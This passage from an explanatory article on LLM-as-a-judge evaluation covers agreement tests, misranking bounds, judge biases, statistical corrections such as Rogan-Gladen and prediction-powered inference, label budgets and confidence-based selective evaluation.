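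4. Test the null hypothesis that the check's figure is no higher than Ruth's reduced figure. If a paired t-test rejects it at the 5% level, the check "wins" against Ruth.
5. Repeat this for Ken and Sofia, and correct for having run three tests. The check passes if it wins against at least half of the reviewers, which here means two of the three.

With the expert allowance, Ruth's figure falls to 72% and the check wins (p < 0.001). With the crowdworker allowance, it falls to 82% and the check does not win (p ≈ 0.09). The check can therefore win even though Ruth matched her colleagues more often. Passing justifies using the check instead of hiring another reviewer of the same kind for the same task, given the savings, but it does not show that the check is right or better than the human reviewers.

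The size of the allowance can decide whether a model passes. In the first version of their paper, Calderon and colleagues found that nearly every model failed when the allowance was below 5 points and nearly every model passed when it was above 30. Results also varied within a single task. When judging photographs of skin lesions, every model passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape. The models tested, such as GPT-4o, are now obsolete.

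The test also requires the same people to label all or nearly all items. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. Their version draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and tests whether disagreement within the group rises by more than a tenth. They tried 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations. Choosing the best prompting method for each model raised this to 95, though picking the best of several results on the same data makes passing easier.

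One of these datasets, a collection of small photographs, has known correct labels, so passing the test can be compared with accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence for the test on a task where people are right 94% of the time.

A pass means much less when people hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed once human agreement, measured with a statistic related to kappa, fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs are below that threshold, although LLM judges are often used to choose the better of two outputs. Omar and colleagues also note that any test based on human labels is affected by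 biases that the people and the model share.

### Agreement varies with the question

A single agreement figure can hide large differences between questions. Kim gives the example of *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), in which agreement between experts and a model ranged from 0.17 to 0.86. The study used 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support. It had four sets of questions, each applied to 50 conversations, with 21 questions in all, such as how far the supporter shifted the focus to themselves. Three communication experts and three language models rated every conversation, and crowdworkers rated them too.

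The figures are weighted kappas, which treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. They ranged from 0.11 to 0.84 between experts, with a median of 0.58. The median between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model used for the main comparison, was 0.60. This favours the model somewhat, because Kumar and colleagues compared its ratings with the median of the three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's.

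The model mostly agreed less with the experts on questions where the experts agreed less with each other. The experts agreed well on whether a response gave practical advice (0.77) and poorly on whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings (0.29). Low agreement between the model and the experts may therefore come from a vague question rather than a poor model. But it still doesn't justify replacing people with the model on that question, even if agreement is high on others.

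In medicine, automated judges may be weakest on safety, the question that matters most. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had clinicians and Gemma-4-31B compare pairs of answers to difficult patient cases. Against the clinicians' individual reviews, the model's kappa was 0.478 for clinical soundness but only 0.204 for safety. The clinicians' agreement with each other on safety was also low, at 0.306. The paper describes the model as about level with the clinicians on safety, but this comparison uses a figure of 0.311 from pairs where the clinicians agreed, which are presumably easier.

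Agreement may also decline as the systems under review change. Kim points out that a judge can agree with people without assessing the same thing. If good answers tend to be longer, a judge that partly rewards length will agree with reviewers until developers train a model to write at length. In the *MeditronFO* experiments, medical training raised one model's HealthBench score by 10 points and made its answers more than 50% longer. Adjusting for length reduced the gain to 4.6 points. Some of the extra text may have been useful, so the adjustment could have removed some real improvement.

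The sample of human-reviewed answers is often too small to measure agreement precisely. If a check agrees with reviewers on 90 of 100 randomly chosen answers, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues derive a bound on how many human labels are needed. They also improve the precision of one agreement measure by up to 41% by selecting items more carefully than at random.

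### High agreement with the wrong ranking

A judge that agrees closely with human reviewers on every system can still rank the systems wrongly. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge with agreement r can overstate or understate a system's score by as much as 1 − r. With 90% agreement, the judge misjudges 10% of the answers. If it wrongly accepts all of those, the score is ten points too high.

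Suppose one assistant gives good answers 80% of the time and another 65%. The judge agrees with reviewers on 90% of the answers from each, but its errors are all rejections for the first assistant and all acceptances for the second. It therefore scores them at 70% and 75%, ranking the worse assistant higher. In general, if r is the rate of agreement for each assistant, the order can be wrong whenever the true scores differ by less than 2(1 − r), which is 20 points here. Guaranteeing the right order for two assistants that are two points apart would require agreement above 99% for both.

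This is the worst case. Errors usually go both ways to some extent, but they can be very one-sided. The merge-conflict judge described earlier rejected about a third of the good merges and accepted none of the bad ones, so its bias was as large as it could be at that level of agreement.

Dorner and colleagues also show misranking on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. They replaced the answer key with the answers of Llama-3 70B, which gets 79% of the questions right, and used it to rank ten leading models from 2024. The order changed drastically. Llama-3, one of the ten, necessarily scored 100% against its own answers. Using GPT-4's answers, 84% of which are right, also distorted the ranking of Claude Sonnet and two imaginary models, which the researchers created by correcting some of Claude's mistakes. When a model corrects a mistake that is also in the key, its new answer no longer matches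 the key, so it loses a point.

HealthBench provides a more recent example. GPT-4.1 and Gemma-4-31B match the physicians' verdicts about equally well, but Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found that they score the same model, gpt-oss-120b, quite differently:

| Part of HealthBench | Score from GPT-4.1 | Score from Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 53.0 | 59.9 |
| Hard conversations | 22.8 | 34.4 |
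| The 34 shared criteria only | 90.6 | 84.2 |

The two graders marked separate runs of the model, but this probably explains little of the gap, since GPT-4.1 gave the model only 57.6 on the full set even when the model reasoned much more. Subtracting a constant would not remove the gap, because Gemma is more generous on two rows and stricter on the third. Physicians had tested both graders only on the 34 shared criteria, while most of HealthBench's 48,562 criteria each apply to only one conversation. The agreement figures are therefore weak evidence of how well either grader applies most of the criteria.

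### Judges that favour their own outputs

Some AI judges have a self-preference bias, meaning they score outputs from their own model, or a close relative, more generously than human reviewers would. Dorner and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found this bias, but the models in those studies are now obsolete.

A judge that ranks its own model first may be biased, or its model may be the best. Measuring the bias requires human labels for each system. Suppose the shop's employees accept 80% of the answers from each of two assistants, and the judge runs on the same model as the first. Per 100 answers, the judge wrongly accepts 8 and wrongly rejects 2 from the first assistant, and makes 5 errors of each kind on the second. Its acceptance rates are therefore 86% and 80%. It agrees with the employees on 90% of the answers from each assistant, so the agreement rates don't show the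 six-point advantage it gives the first.

A 2026 comparison does not suggest that AI judges strongly favour models from their own family, though its evidence is indirect. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had three judges compare their medical version of Apertus, an open model, with MedGemma, which belongs to the same family as one of the judges, Gemma-4-31B. Apertus won 41.4% of the comparisons with Gemma as judge and 28.9% with Qwen3.8-27B, an unrelated judge, which is the opposite of what strong favouritism by Gemma should produce. The judges may differ in other ways that hide a smaller bias, so the researchers report results for each judge as well as the majority vote. *JHealthBench-L* addresses the same problem by also reporting a model's rank under a second grader when the first grader and the model come from the same developer.

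### When agreement is enough

Agreement is still a sensible first screen because it is easy to measure, and a judge that agrees with reviewers much less than they agree with each other is probably not worth further testing. Kim objects to using agreement as the main justification for replacing people, but allows that it may be adequate for low-stakes benchmarking, as opposed to clinical monitoring or mental health audits. If the shop uses the check only to choose which answers a trainer should look at first, a mistake wastes a few minutes.

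Agreement with reviewers can also be enough when differences are large. If a judge agrees with reviewers 90% of the time on each of two assistants, and its scores for them differ by more than 20 points, the order must be right apart from sampling error. The *MeditronFO* results fit this pattern. The original Apertus won 3.4% of its comparisons with MedGemma when Gemma-4-31B judged and 3.0% when Qwen3.8-27B did, so the choice between these judges did not change the conclusion. A medical version of Gemma-3 won 58.8% with the first judge and 52.8% with the second, and the second figure is compatible with a draw. To settle a comparison that close, researchers need human labels for both models to estimate the judge's bias on each. When the judge is less accurate than the model it grades, its verdicts can at best halve the number of labels required.

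## Correcting automated scores with a small human-labelled sample

The shop's check has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If it grades one assistant that is right 50% of the time and another that is right 80% of the time, it scores them at 60% and 78%, so the 30-point gap shrinks to 18. Running the check on more answers would not help, because its error rates would stay the same. But if employees label a small calibration set, the shop can estimate how far off the scores are and correct them.

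### The Rogan-Gladen correction

One correction comes from medicine. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect screening test. Write θ for the true share of good answers, p for the share the check accepts, q1 for its sensitivity and q0 for its specificity. In these symbols, the earlier formula for the share of answers accepted is:

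p = q1 × θ + (1 − q0) × (1 − θ) = (q0 + q1 − 1) × θ + (1 − q0)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) ÷ (q0 + q1 − 1)

For the two assistants, this works out as:

(0.60 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ 0.6 = 0.50

(0.78 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ 0.6 = 0.80

The results are exact only because the example supplies the exact error rates. In practice the shop has to estimate them from its labels, and any mistake in those estimates carries over into the corrected score. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance:

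variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] ÷ (q0 + q1 − 1)²

Here n is the number of answers that only the check has graded, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of answers that employees labelled bad and good. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. More automated verdicts shrink the first term almost to zero, but only more labels shrink the other two. The final division makes the margin 1.67 times as wide for this check, and five times as wide for a check whose sensitivity and specificity add to only 1.2.

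Lee and colleagues simulated a check with these error rates, using 1,000 automated verdicts and 200 labels. About 95% of the corrected intervals contained the true score, as they should. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except at the few levels of accuracy where the check's errors roughly cancel.

They also suggest a way to divide the labels between good and bad answers. The shop would start with a pilot of about ten of each, estimate the error rates, and then aim for this ratio:

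m0 ÷ m1 = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q0) ÷ (1 − q1)]

For an assistant that is right only 20% of the time, the check accepts 42% of the answers, and the sample should contain about 2.4 times as many bad answers as good ones, or 141 and 59 out of 200 labels. With unlimited automated verdicts, this gives a margin of ±10.4 points, compared with ±12.1 for an even split. But the rule depends on both rates being close to 1, and 0.7 is not. A plain random sample, with about 160 bad answers and 40 good ones, does slightly better at ±10.0. It is also easier to collect, because the shop does not know which answers are bad until somebody has labelled them.

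### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced another correction, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. It does not need the check's sensitivity or specificity. Counting a good or accepted answer as 1 and a bad or rejected one as 0, the formula is:

estimate = average of the check's verdicts + average of (human verdict − check's verdict) on the labelled answers

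Suppose the check accepts 60% of many thousands of answers. Employees label a random sample of 200 and call 106 of them good, which is 53%. The check accepts 126 of the same 200, or 63%. Its rate on the sample is therefore ten percentage points too high, and the corrected score is 60 − 10 = 50%.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the check's verdicts a weight, λ:

estimate = human average on the labelled answers + λ × (check's average on the other answers − check's average on the labelled answers)

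The check accepted 63% of the sample but only 60% of the rest. The sample therefore probably contains more good answers than usual, and the human average of 53% is probably a little high. The weight determines how much of the three-point difference to subtract. A weight of 0 ignores the check, and a weight of 1 gives the unweighted formula. With m labelled answers and n others, the most precise choice is:

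λ = covariance of the human and automated verdicts ÷ [(1 + m/n) × variance of the automated verdicts]

When automated verdicts are unlimited, the weight equals the chance that an accepted answer is good minus the chance that a rejected one is. Suppose 96 of the 126 accepted answers in the sample were good, as were 10 of the 74 rejected ones. The weight is then 96/126 − 10/74, or about 0.63, and the estimate is 53 − 0.63 × 3 = 51.1%. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives 47.9% from the same labels.

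Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that survey statisticians already had both versions, under the names "difference estimator" and "generalized regression estimator". Statisticians use these estimators to combine a small survey with information available for everyone.

### Four ways to use 200 labels

We can tell which method is best from their margins of error, but not from a single sample, where any of them may do well by luck. Suppose the assistant is right half the time, the shop has 200 labels, and automated verdicts are unlimited.

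| Method | Variance | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, with 100 good and 100 bad answers | (0.25 × 0.21/100 + 0.25 × 0.09/100) ÷ 0.36 = 0.00208 | ±8.9 |
| Human labels alone | 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200 = 0.00125 | ±6.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference, unweighted | (0.20 − 0.10²) ÷ 200 = 0.00095 | ±6.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted | 0.00125 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.00078 | ±5.5 |

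In the third row, 0.20 is the share of answers on which the check and the employees disagree, and 0.10 is the average gap between their verdicts. In the last row, 0.375 is the squared correlation between the two sets of verdicts:

squared correlation = θ(1 − θ) × (q0 + q1 − 1)² ÷ [p(1 − p)] = 0.25 × 0.36 ÷ 0.24 = 0.375

The Rogan-Gladen correction removes the bias, but it adds so much noise that the shop would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the check and taking a simple average of the human labels.

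Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large random samples, Rogan-Gladen is less precise than even the unweighted form of prediction-powered inference, unless the check is perfect. Rogan-Gladen uses the labels only to estimate the check's error rates. It does not use the share of labelled answers that are good, which in a random sample is direct evidence of the assistant's accuracy.

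Lee and colleagues work out how good a check must be for Rogan-Gladen to beat human labels alone. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% for an assistant that is right half the time. By the same formula, the minimum is 89% for an assistant that is right 80% of the time and 93% for one that is right 90% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

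### When the labels come from a different mix of answers

Rogan-Gladen is still the better choice when the share of good answers differs between the labelled data and the data under test. Suppose the shop labelled answers from an old assistant that was right 80% of the time, and now wants to score a new one that is right 50% of the time. The check accepted 78% of the old answers and accepts 60% of the new ones. Leaving sampling error aside, the old labels lead to these estimates for the new assistant:

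| Method | Estimate | Error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 80% | +30 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted | 70% | +20 |
| Prediction-powered inference, unweighted | 62% | +12 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 50% | 0 |

The check scored the old assistant two points too low, so the unweighted method adds two points to a score that is already ten points too high. The weighted method starts from 80% and subtracts only 0.56 times the 18-point drop in the check's score.

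Fiedler (2026) shows how the methods are related in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. To stay unbiased when the mix changes, the weighted formula needs a weight of 1 ÷ (q0 + q1 − 1), which turns it into the Rogan-Gladen formula. The weight here is 1.67, which gives 80 − 1.67 × 18 = 50. The larger weight removes the bias but also magnifies any noise in the difference between the two scores.

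Such changes in the mix are common. Lee and colleagues note that teams often build a calibration set in advance to study a judge's errors, then use it for new data with different accuracy. Rogan-Gladen allows for the difference in accuracy, but it assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the old and new data. This is plausible when the judge's model and prompt stay the same, but it isn't guaranteed, because the new assistant may make different kinds of mistakes.

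Fiedler tested the assumption by comparing two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with known answers. Mistral Large was the judge. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in points, with 95% intervals for the corrected estimates.

| | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one calibration set for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
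| Rogan-Gladen, a set for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference, a set for each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

Gemma was better than Qwen in biology, but sharing a calibration set made it look much worse, with an interval far from the true difference. The judge's sensitivity and specificity summed to only 1.09 on Gemma's answers, barely above the 1 expected from guessing, and to 1.38 on Qwen's. Weighted prediction-powered inference got the direction right but exaggerated the difference.

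The maths result is more worrying in one respect, because there was little warning. The sums were 1.40 and 1.52, a difference that could be chance, yet the shared set produced a confident finding in favour of Qwen when the models were practically level. Fiedler advises researchers to report each model's sum and the uncertainty in the difference between them, and to weaken their claims when the figures look bad. Estimating the sums requires labels for both models, which reduces the saving from using a shared set.

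### How many labels are enough

Kim treats the choice as one to make before the study starts. In her two-stage design, a language model rates every item and people then rate a random subset. Because the researcher decides which items people rate, the corrected average remains valid even if the model predicts human ratings badly, although it is then less precise.

The calculation starts from the number of human ratings the study would need without any automated ones. It also needs R², the squared correlation between the human ratings and the ratings predicted from the model's. Kim's variance formula can be rearranged as:

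human ratings needed = target × (1 − R²) ÷ (1 − R² × target ÷ automated ratings)

In her main example, the target is the precision of 200 human ratings, R² is 0.7 and the model rates 2,000 items. The formula gives 200 × 0.3 ÷ 0.93 = 64.5, so 65 human ratings are enough. Rating more items automatically soon stops helping, because the number cannot fall below 200 × 0.3 = 60. The same formula gives these numbers for other cases:

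| R² | 400 automated ratings | 2,000 automated ratings | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 178 | 164 | 160 |
| 0.375 (the shop's check) | 154 | 130 | 125 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

Raising R² from 0.375 to 0.7 saves more human ratings than adding any number of automated ratings, so improving the judge is usually a better use of effort than running it on more items.

The researcher must guess R² in advance, usually from a pilot study, and guessing too high makes the estimate less precise than planned. If the shop plans for 0.7 and collects 65 labels, but the true figure is 0.5, its estimate will be only as precise as one based on 126 human labels.

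*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives rules of thumb based on simulations. A judge is worth using if its R² is at least about 0.4. At that level, each human label counts for about one and a half labels. The shop's check is just below 0.4. At about 0.2, the gain can be as small as 6%, and below that, a corrected result will probably be no better than one from the human labels alone. Arawjo advises at least 30 human labels for each system or condition, and his software does not report corrected results with fewer than 15.

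He also warns against rewriting the judge's prompt to fix disagreements in the calibration set, because the correction would then be too small.

Kim's design can also assign more human ratings to the kinds of item that the model judges badly. Suppose the shop has 500 answers about delivery, where R² is 0.8, and 500 about returns, where it is 0.3. To match the precision of 200 human labels, employees need to label at least 94 answers, 33 about delivery and 61 about returns. If they instead labelled 150 delivery answers and 45 returns answers, they would do more than twice the work for the same precision. When computing the overall score, the shop must weight each group by its true share of all answers, or the returns answers will count too much.

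However, the saving over a simple random sample is modest. With one sampling rate for both groups, the shop would need about 102 labels instead of 94. Across the cases Kim examined, the saving reached 12.9% when R² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, but was barely 2% with values of 0.6 and 0.3. A team that doesn't know in advance where its judge is weak therefore loses little by sampling at random.

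### Why a weaker judge can at most halve the labels

A judge may not be able to reach an R² of 0.7 on the systems that people most want to evaluate. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, the squared correlation (R²) between its verdicts and the true ones is at most 0.5. Automated verdicts can multiply the value of each human label by at most 1 ÷ (1 − R²), which is at most two in this case. With such a judge, the shop would still need at least 100 human labels to match 200 human labels used alone.

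To see why, suppose an assistant gives 900 good answers and 100 bad ones, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. What those mistakes are makes a large difference:

- If the judge accepts all 100 bad answers, it accepts everything, and its verdicts are worthless.
- If it accepts 50 bad answers and rejects 50 good ones, half of its rejections are wrong, and each human label counts for 1.25.
- If it catches every bad answer but also rejects 100 good ones, each human label counts for 1.8.

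The judge agrees with the human labels 90% of the time in all three cases. It makes as many mistakes as there are bad answers, so its verdicts do not separate good answers from bad ones very well.

The theorem assumes that the true labels are yes or no, that people label a random sample of items, and that the correction is unbiased. The judge's accuracy, meaning how often it agrees with the true labels, must be at least 50% but no higher than the share of the model's answers that are good. For yes-or-no verdicts, Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method using only the verdicts and labels can beat weighted prediction-powered inference, so a different formula of this kind would not get around the limit.

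The shop's check helps less as the assistant improves, even though the check has not changed. When the assistant is right only half the time, the check agrees with employees on 80% of answers, so the limit does not apply and each human label counts as 1.6 labels. Once the assistant is right 90% of the time, the check agrees with employees on 88% of answers, which is below the assistant's own accuracy, and each human label counts as 1.3.

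In experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, the gains were often well below a factor of two. Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3 70B as judges on the MMLU exam, and the gain exceeded two only when they graded Llama-2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot answers, the gain from using GPT-4 as a judge stayed below two for all six models. The theorem also applies to newer models, because it depends on how the judge compares with the model under test, not on how good either one is.

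Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helps somewhat. When the researchers used the probability that Llama-3.1 405B gave to each answer, every gain increased, but the factor for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was better than the judge, stayed below two. This is consistent with an extension of the theorem to such scores.

The need for human labels can fall further when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, a shop assistant may struggle to find the right clause in a long returns policy, but a judge that already has the clause can easily tell whether the answer matches it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. Dorner and colleagues also mention specialised judges trained on plenty of labelled data, and weaker models that people use to save money, as cases where larger reductions are possible.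 In their experiments, using separate samples for different groups rarely beat the factor of two for leading models.

### When the calibration set is very small

In large samples, weighted prediction-powered inference is never worse than human labels alone, because it can set the weight of a useless judge to zero. With few labels, the estimate of the weight is noisy, and Mani and colleagues show that the method can then do worse than ignoring the judge. For normally distributed data and unlimited automated verdicts, the judge helps only if its correlation with the human labels exceeds 1 ÷ √(labels − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.14 with 50. The shop's check has a correlation of 0.61, well above both thresholds, though the formula is only a rough guide for yes-or-no labels.

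Weak judges may not improve on the human labels alone. Chen and colleagues compared the correction methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used a tenth of the votes as the calibration set, which left only 41 to 49 labels per comparison. In half of the six combinations of judge and models, sensitivity and specificity added up to just 1.14. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, which makes them almost uninformative, and 27 to 30 points wide with the weighted method. An ordinary interval from the human votes alone would be about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have added nothing.

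Using the same few labels to choose the weight and to calculate the margin also tends to make the margin too narrow. Mani and colleagues study a remedy in which the researcher splits the labels in half, chooses the weight on one half and applies it to the other, then swaps the halves and averages the results. This makes the margins more accurate, but the judge has to be somewhat better before its scores help, because each weight is based on half as many labels.

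The formulas understate uncertainty when the check matches the employees on all 30 labelled answers. They give a correction of zero with no margin of error, even though 30 matches out of 30 are compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the labelled set, one that the judge wrongly accepts and one that it wrongly rejects, and disclosing this in the results.

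Another approach is to rule out implausible error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds the combination of true score, sensitivity and specificity that best fits all the labels and verdicts. The method considers only error rates within a range that the labelled items make likely, and this range narrows as labels accumulate. The restriction reduces noise but introduces a small bias if the true rates lie outside the range.

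The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all items alike. A version that estimates separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. A 30% reduction in squared error makes the typical error about 16% smaller, which is useful but does not remove the need for labels.

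### Biases that differ between groups

A single correction for all answers can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the check scores long answers ten points too high and short ones ten points too low, and the assistant writes equal numbers of each. The average correction is zero. If a new version writes long answers 80% of the time, its average score will be six points too high, and the old calibration set won't show this error.

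Arawjo constructs an example in which an automated judge's bias towards long text hides a real improvement. A student adds style rules to an AI tool that gives feedback on practice job interviews, which makes the feedback better but shorter. On 60 interviews, the judge scores the new version 0.08 points lower out of 25, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98, so the rules seem to have had no effect. The student then labels 15 items from each version and uses prediction-powered inference to estimate a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The true gain in the simulated data is 1.5 points.

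The student's labels for each version showed how far off the judge's scores were, so the student did not need to know that the judge favoured length. Agreement between the judge and the student was high, at 0.83 where 1 is perfect, and that figure alone would have given no reason to doubt the original result.

This corrects the average for each version but not the individual verdicts. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects the verdicts themselves. The judge compares two answers and estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first. These probabilities may be right on average but too high when, for example, the first answer is longer. Multicalibration requires them to match people's choices within many groups at once, such as comparisons where one answer is longer, appears first or comes from the judge's own model family.

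One method trains a second model on comparisons that people have labelled. This model receives the judge's probability and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ, and learns where the judge is too confident or not confident enough. Nobody has to list the groups in advance, provided the summary contains enough information to reveal the pattern of errors. Across five datasets, the median reduction in the largest error within a group was about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. Telling the second model which answer was longer reduced the length error by a further 32% on average. The judge's accuracy also rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points.

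These gains require many more labels than correcting an average does. The datasets range from 709 to about 73,900 comparisons, and the remaining position error was 2.8% on the largest but 13.4% on the smallest. Scores for rare groups are the hardest to correct. If 2% of the shop's customers write in Welsh, a random sample of 200 answers will include about four of theirs, too few to reveal a bias. The shop would have to sample those answers separately to find out how the check scores them.

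## Sending uncertain cases to people

Even with a corrected average, a wrong answer that the check accepts still reaches the customer. To catch these errors, the shop could ask employees to review the answers the check is least sure about. This helps only if the check is less sure when it is more likely to be wrong.

### What "90% sure" should mean

A check has good confidence calibration if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence, 90% should be correct. A reliability table tests this by grouping verdicts by confidence and comparing each group with human labels. Suppose the shop's check gets 860 of 1,000 verdicts right, as follows:

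| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 546 | 91% | +8 |
| 90% | 200 | 168 | 84% | +6 |
| 75% | 120 | 90 | 75% | 0 |
| 60% | 80 | 56 | 70% | −10 |

The check is overconfident in the top two groups and underconfident in the bottom one. The expected calibration error is the average size of the gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts:

0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.12 × 0 + 0.08 × 10 = 6.8 points

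The shop could fix the gaps by reading "99%" as 91%, and so on. That would not change which verdicts rank lowest, and the ranking determines what goes to people. A check that gave every verdict 86% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing cases to review. A separate measure, AUROC, scores the ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The shop's check scores 0.64.

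A correction that works for one kind of question may also fail for another. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. A correction based on easy delivery questions could therefore leave the check overconfident about difficult returns. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier studies of judges' confidence had not tested whether such a correction carries over from one task to another.

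### Where the confidence comes from

A language model computes a probability for each word it might write next, so the shop can use the probability of the word "correct" or "incorrect" as the confidence. The shop can also ask the model to state a percentage, or run the model many times on the same answer and count how often the verdicts match. If 45 of 50 runs give "correct", the confidence is 90%.

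Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025) introduced a fourth method, simulated annotators, in *Trust or Escalate*. They showed the model a few choices that one person had made between pairs of answers and asked it to judge a new pair. They repeated this with other people's choices and averaged the resulting probabilities to get a confidence score, which is low when the simulated people disagree. The table shows how the methods performed when GPT-4-turbo predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

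| Source of confidence | Calibration error, in points | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict | 21.7 | 0.642 |
| Percentage stated by the model | 21.5 | 0.550 |
| Simulated annotators with random labels | 11.3 | 0.705 |
| Simulated annotators with real labels | 9.5 | 0.723 |

In the third row, coin flips replaced the people's choices, but most of the improvement remained. Averaging over varied examples therefore seems to matter more than imitating real people.

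Stated confidence is still unreliable in models newer than GPT-4-turbo. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. Several models did worse than a calibrated random guesser, while two did better than the human tester.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, gave a recent OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-terra, written descriptions of 500 three-sided dice and asked it to predict the results of 100 rolls of each. Its confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information about the die's bias, and 0.4 when it revealed only that the die was weighted. The two groups of predictions were about equally wrong, and sending the least confident ones for review would have done no better than choosing at random. Dice are an artificial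 test, but the right answer is known exactly.

### How a small labelled set fixes the threshold

In selective evaluation, the check decides every item on which its confidence reaches a threshold and passes the rest on. Coverage is the share of items it decides. Setting the threshold at 90% to get 90% agreement with people assumes that the check's confidence is perfectly calibrated. When Jung and colleagues tried this with GPT-4-turbo on summaries of online posts, agreement reached 90% in only 42% of 1,000 runs.

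Their own method uses a few hundred human labels to choose the threshold. For the shop, it would work like this:

1. Employees label a random sample of 500 answers, and the check judges the same answers.
2. The shop sets a limit on disagreement, say 10%, and decides how often it can tolerate a threshold that breaks this limit, say 10% of the time.
3. Starting with a very high threshold, the shop counts how often the check and the employees disagree on the verdicts that reach it. It then calculates the highest true rate of disagreement that is reasonably compatible with that count.
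4. The shop lowers the threshold in steps until this upper limit exceeds 10%, and uses the last threshold that passed.

| Threshold | Verdicts that reach it | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 21 | 7.0% | 9.3% |
| 0.85 | 350 | 30 | 8.6% | 10.8% |

The shop would choose 0.90, and the check would decide 60% of the answers. At 0.85 the observed disagreement rate is still below 10%, but the true rate might not be. The upper limit allows for luck: it is the largest rate at which the binomial formula gives at least a 10% chance of so few disagreements. With GPT-4-turbo alone, thresholds based on the observed rate, without this allowance, met the target in only 47.5% of runs on the summaries.

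The guarantee can be written with α for the limit on disagreement and δ for the tolerated chance of failure:

P(check agrees with people, given that its confidence reaches the threshold) ≥ 1 − α

This guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of the labelled sample. It applies to the average over the verdicts that the check decides, so all the disagreements could still concern a single kind of question. It concerns agreement with the label people gave, usually the majority's choice, rather than with the truth. It also depends on the labelled sample coming from the same source as the later items.

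### How many items the check can decide

Jung and colleagues used three judges in a chain. The cheapest, Mistral-7B, went first and passed uncertain items to GPT-3.5, which passed the remaining uncertain ones to GPT-4-turbo. If that model was unsure too, the item got no verdict. With 500 labels to set the thresholds, the chain had the following coverage:

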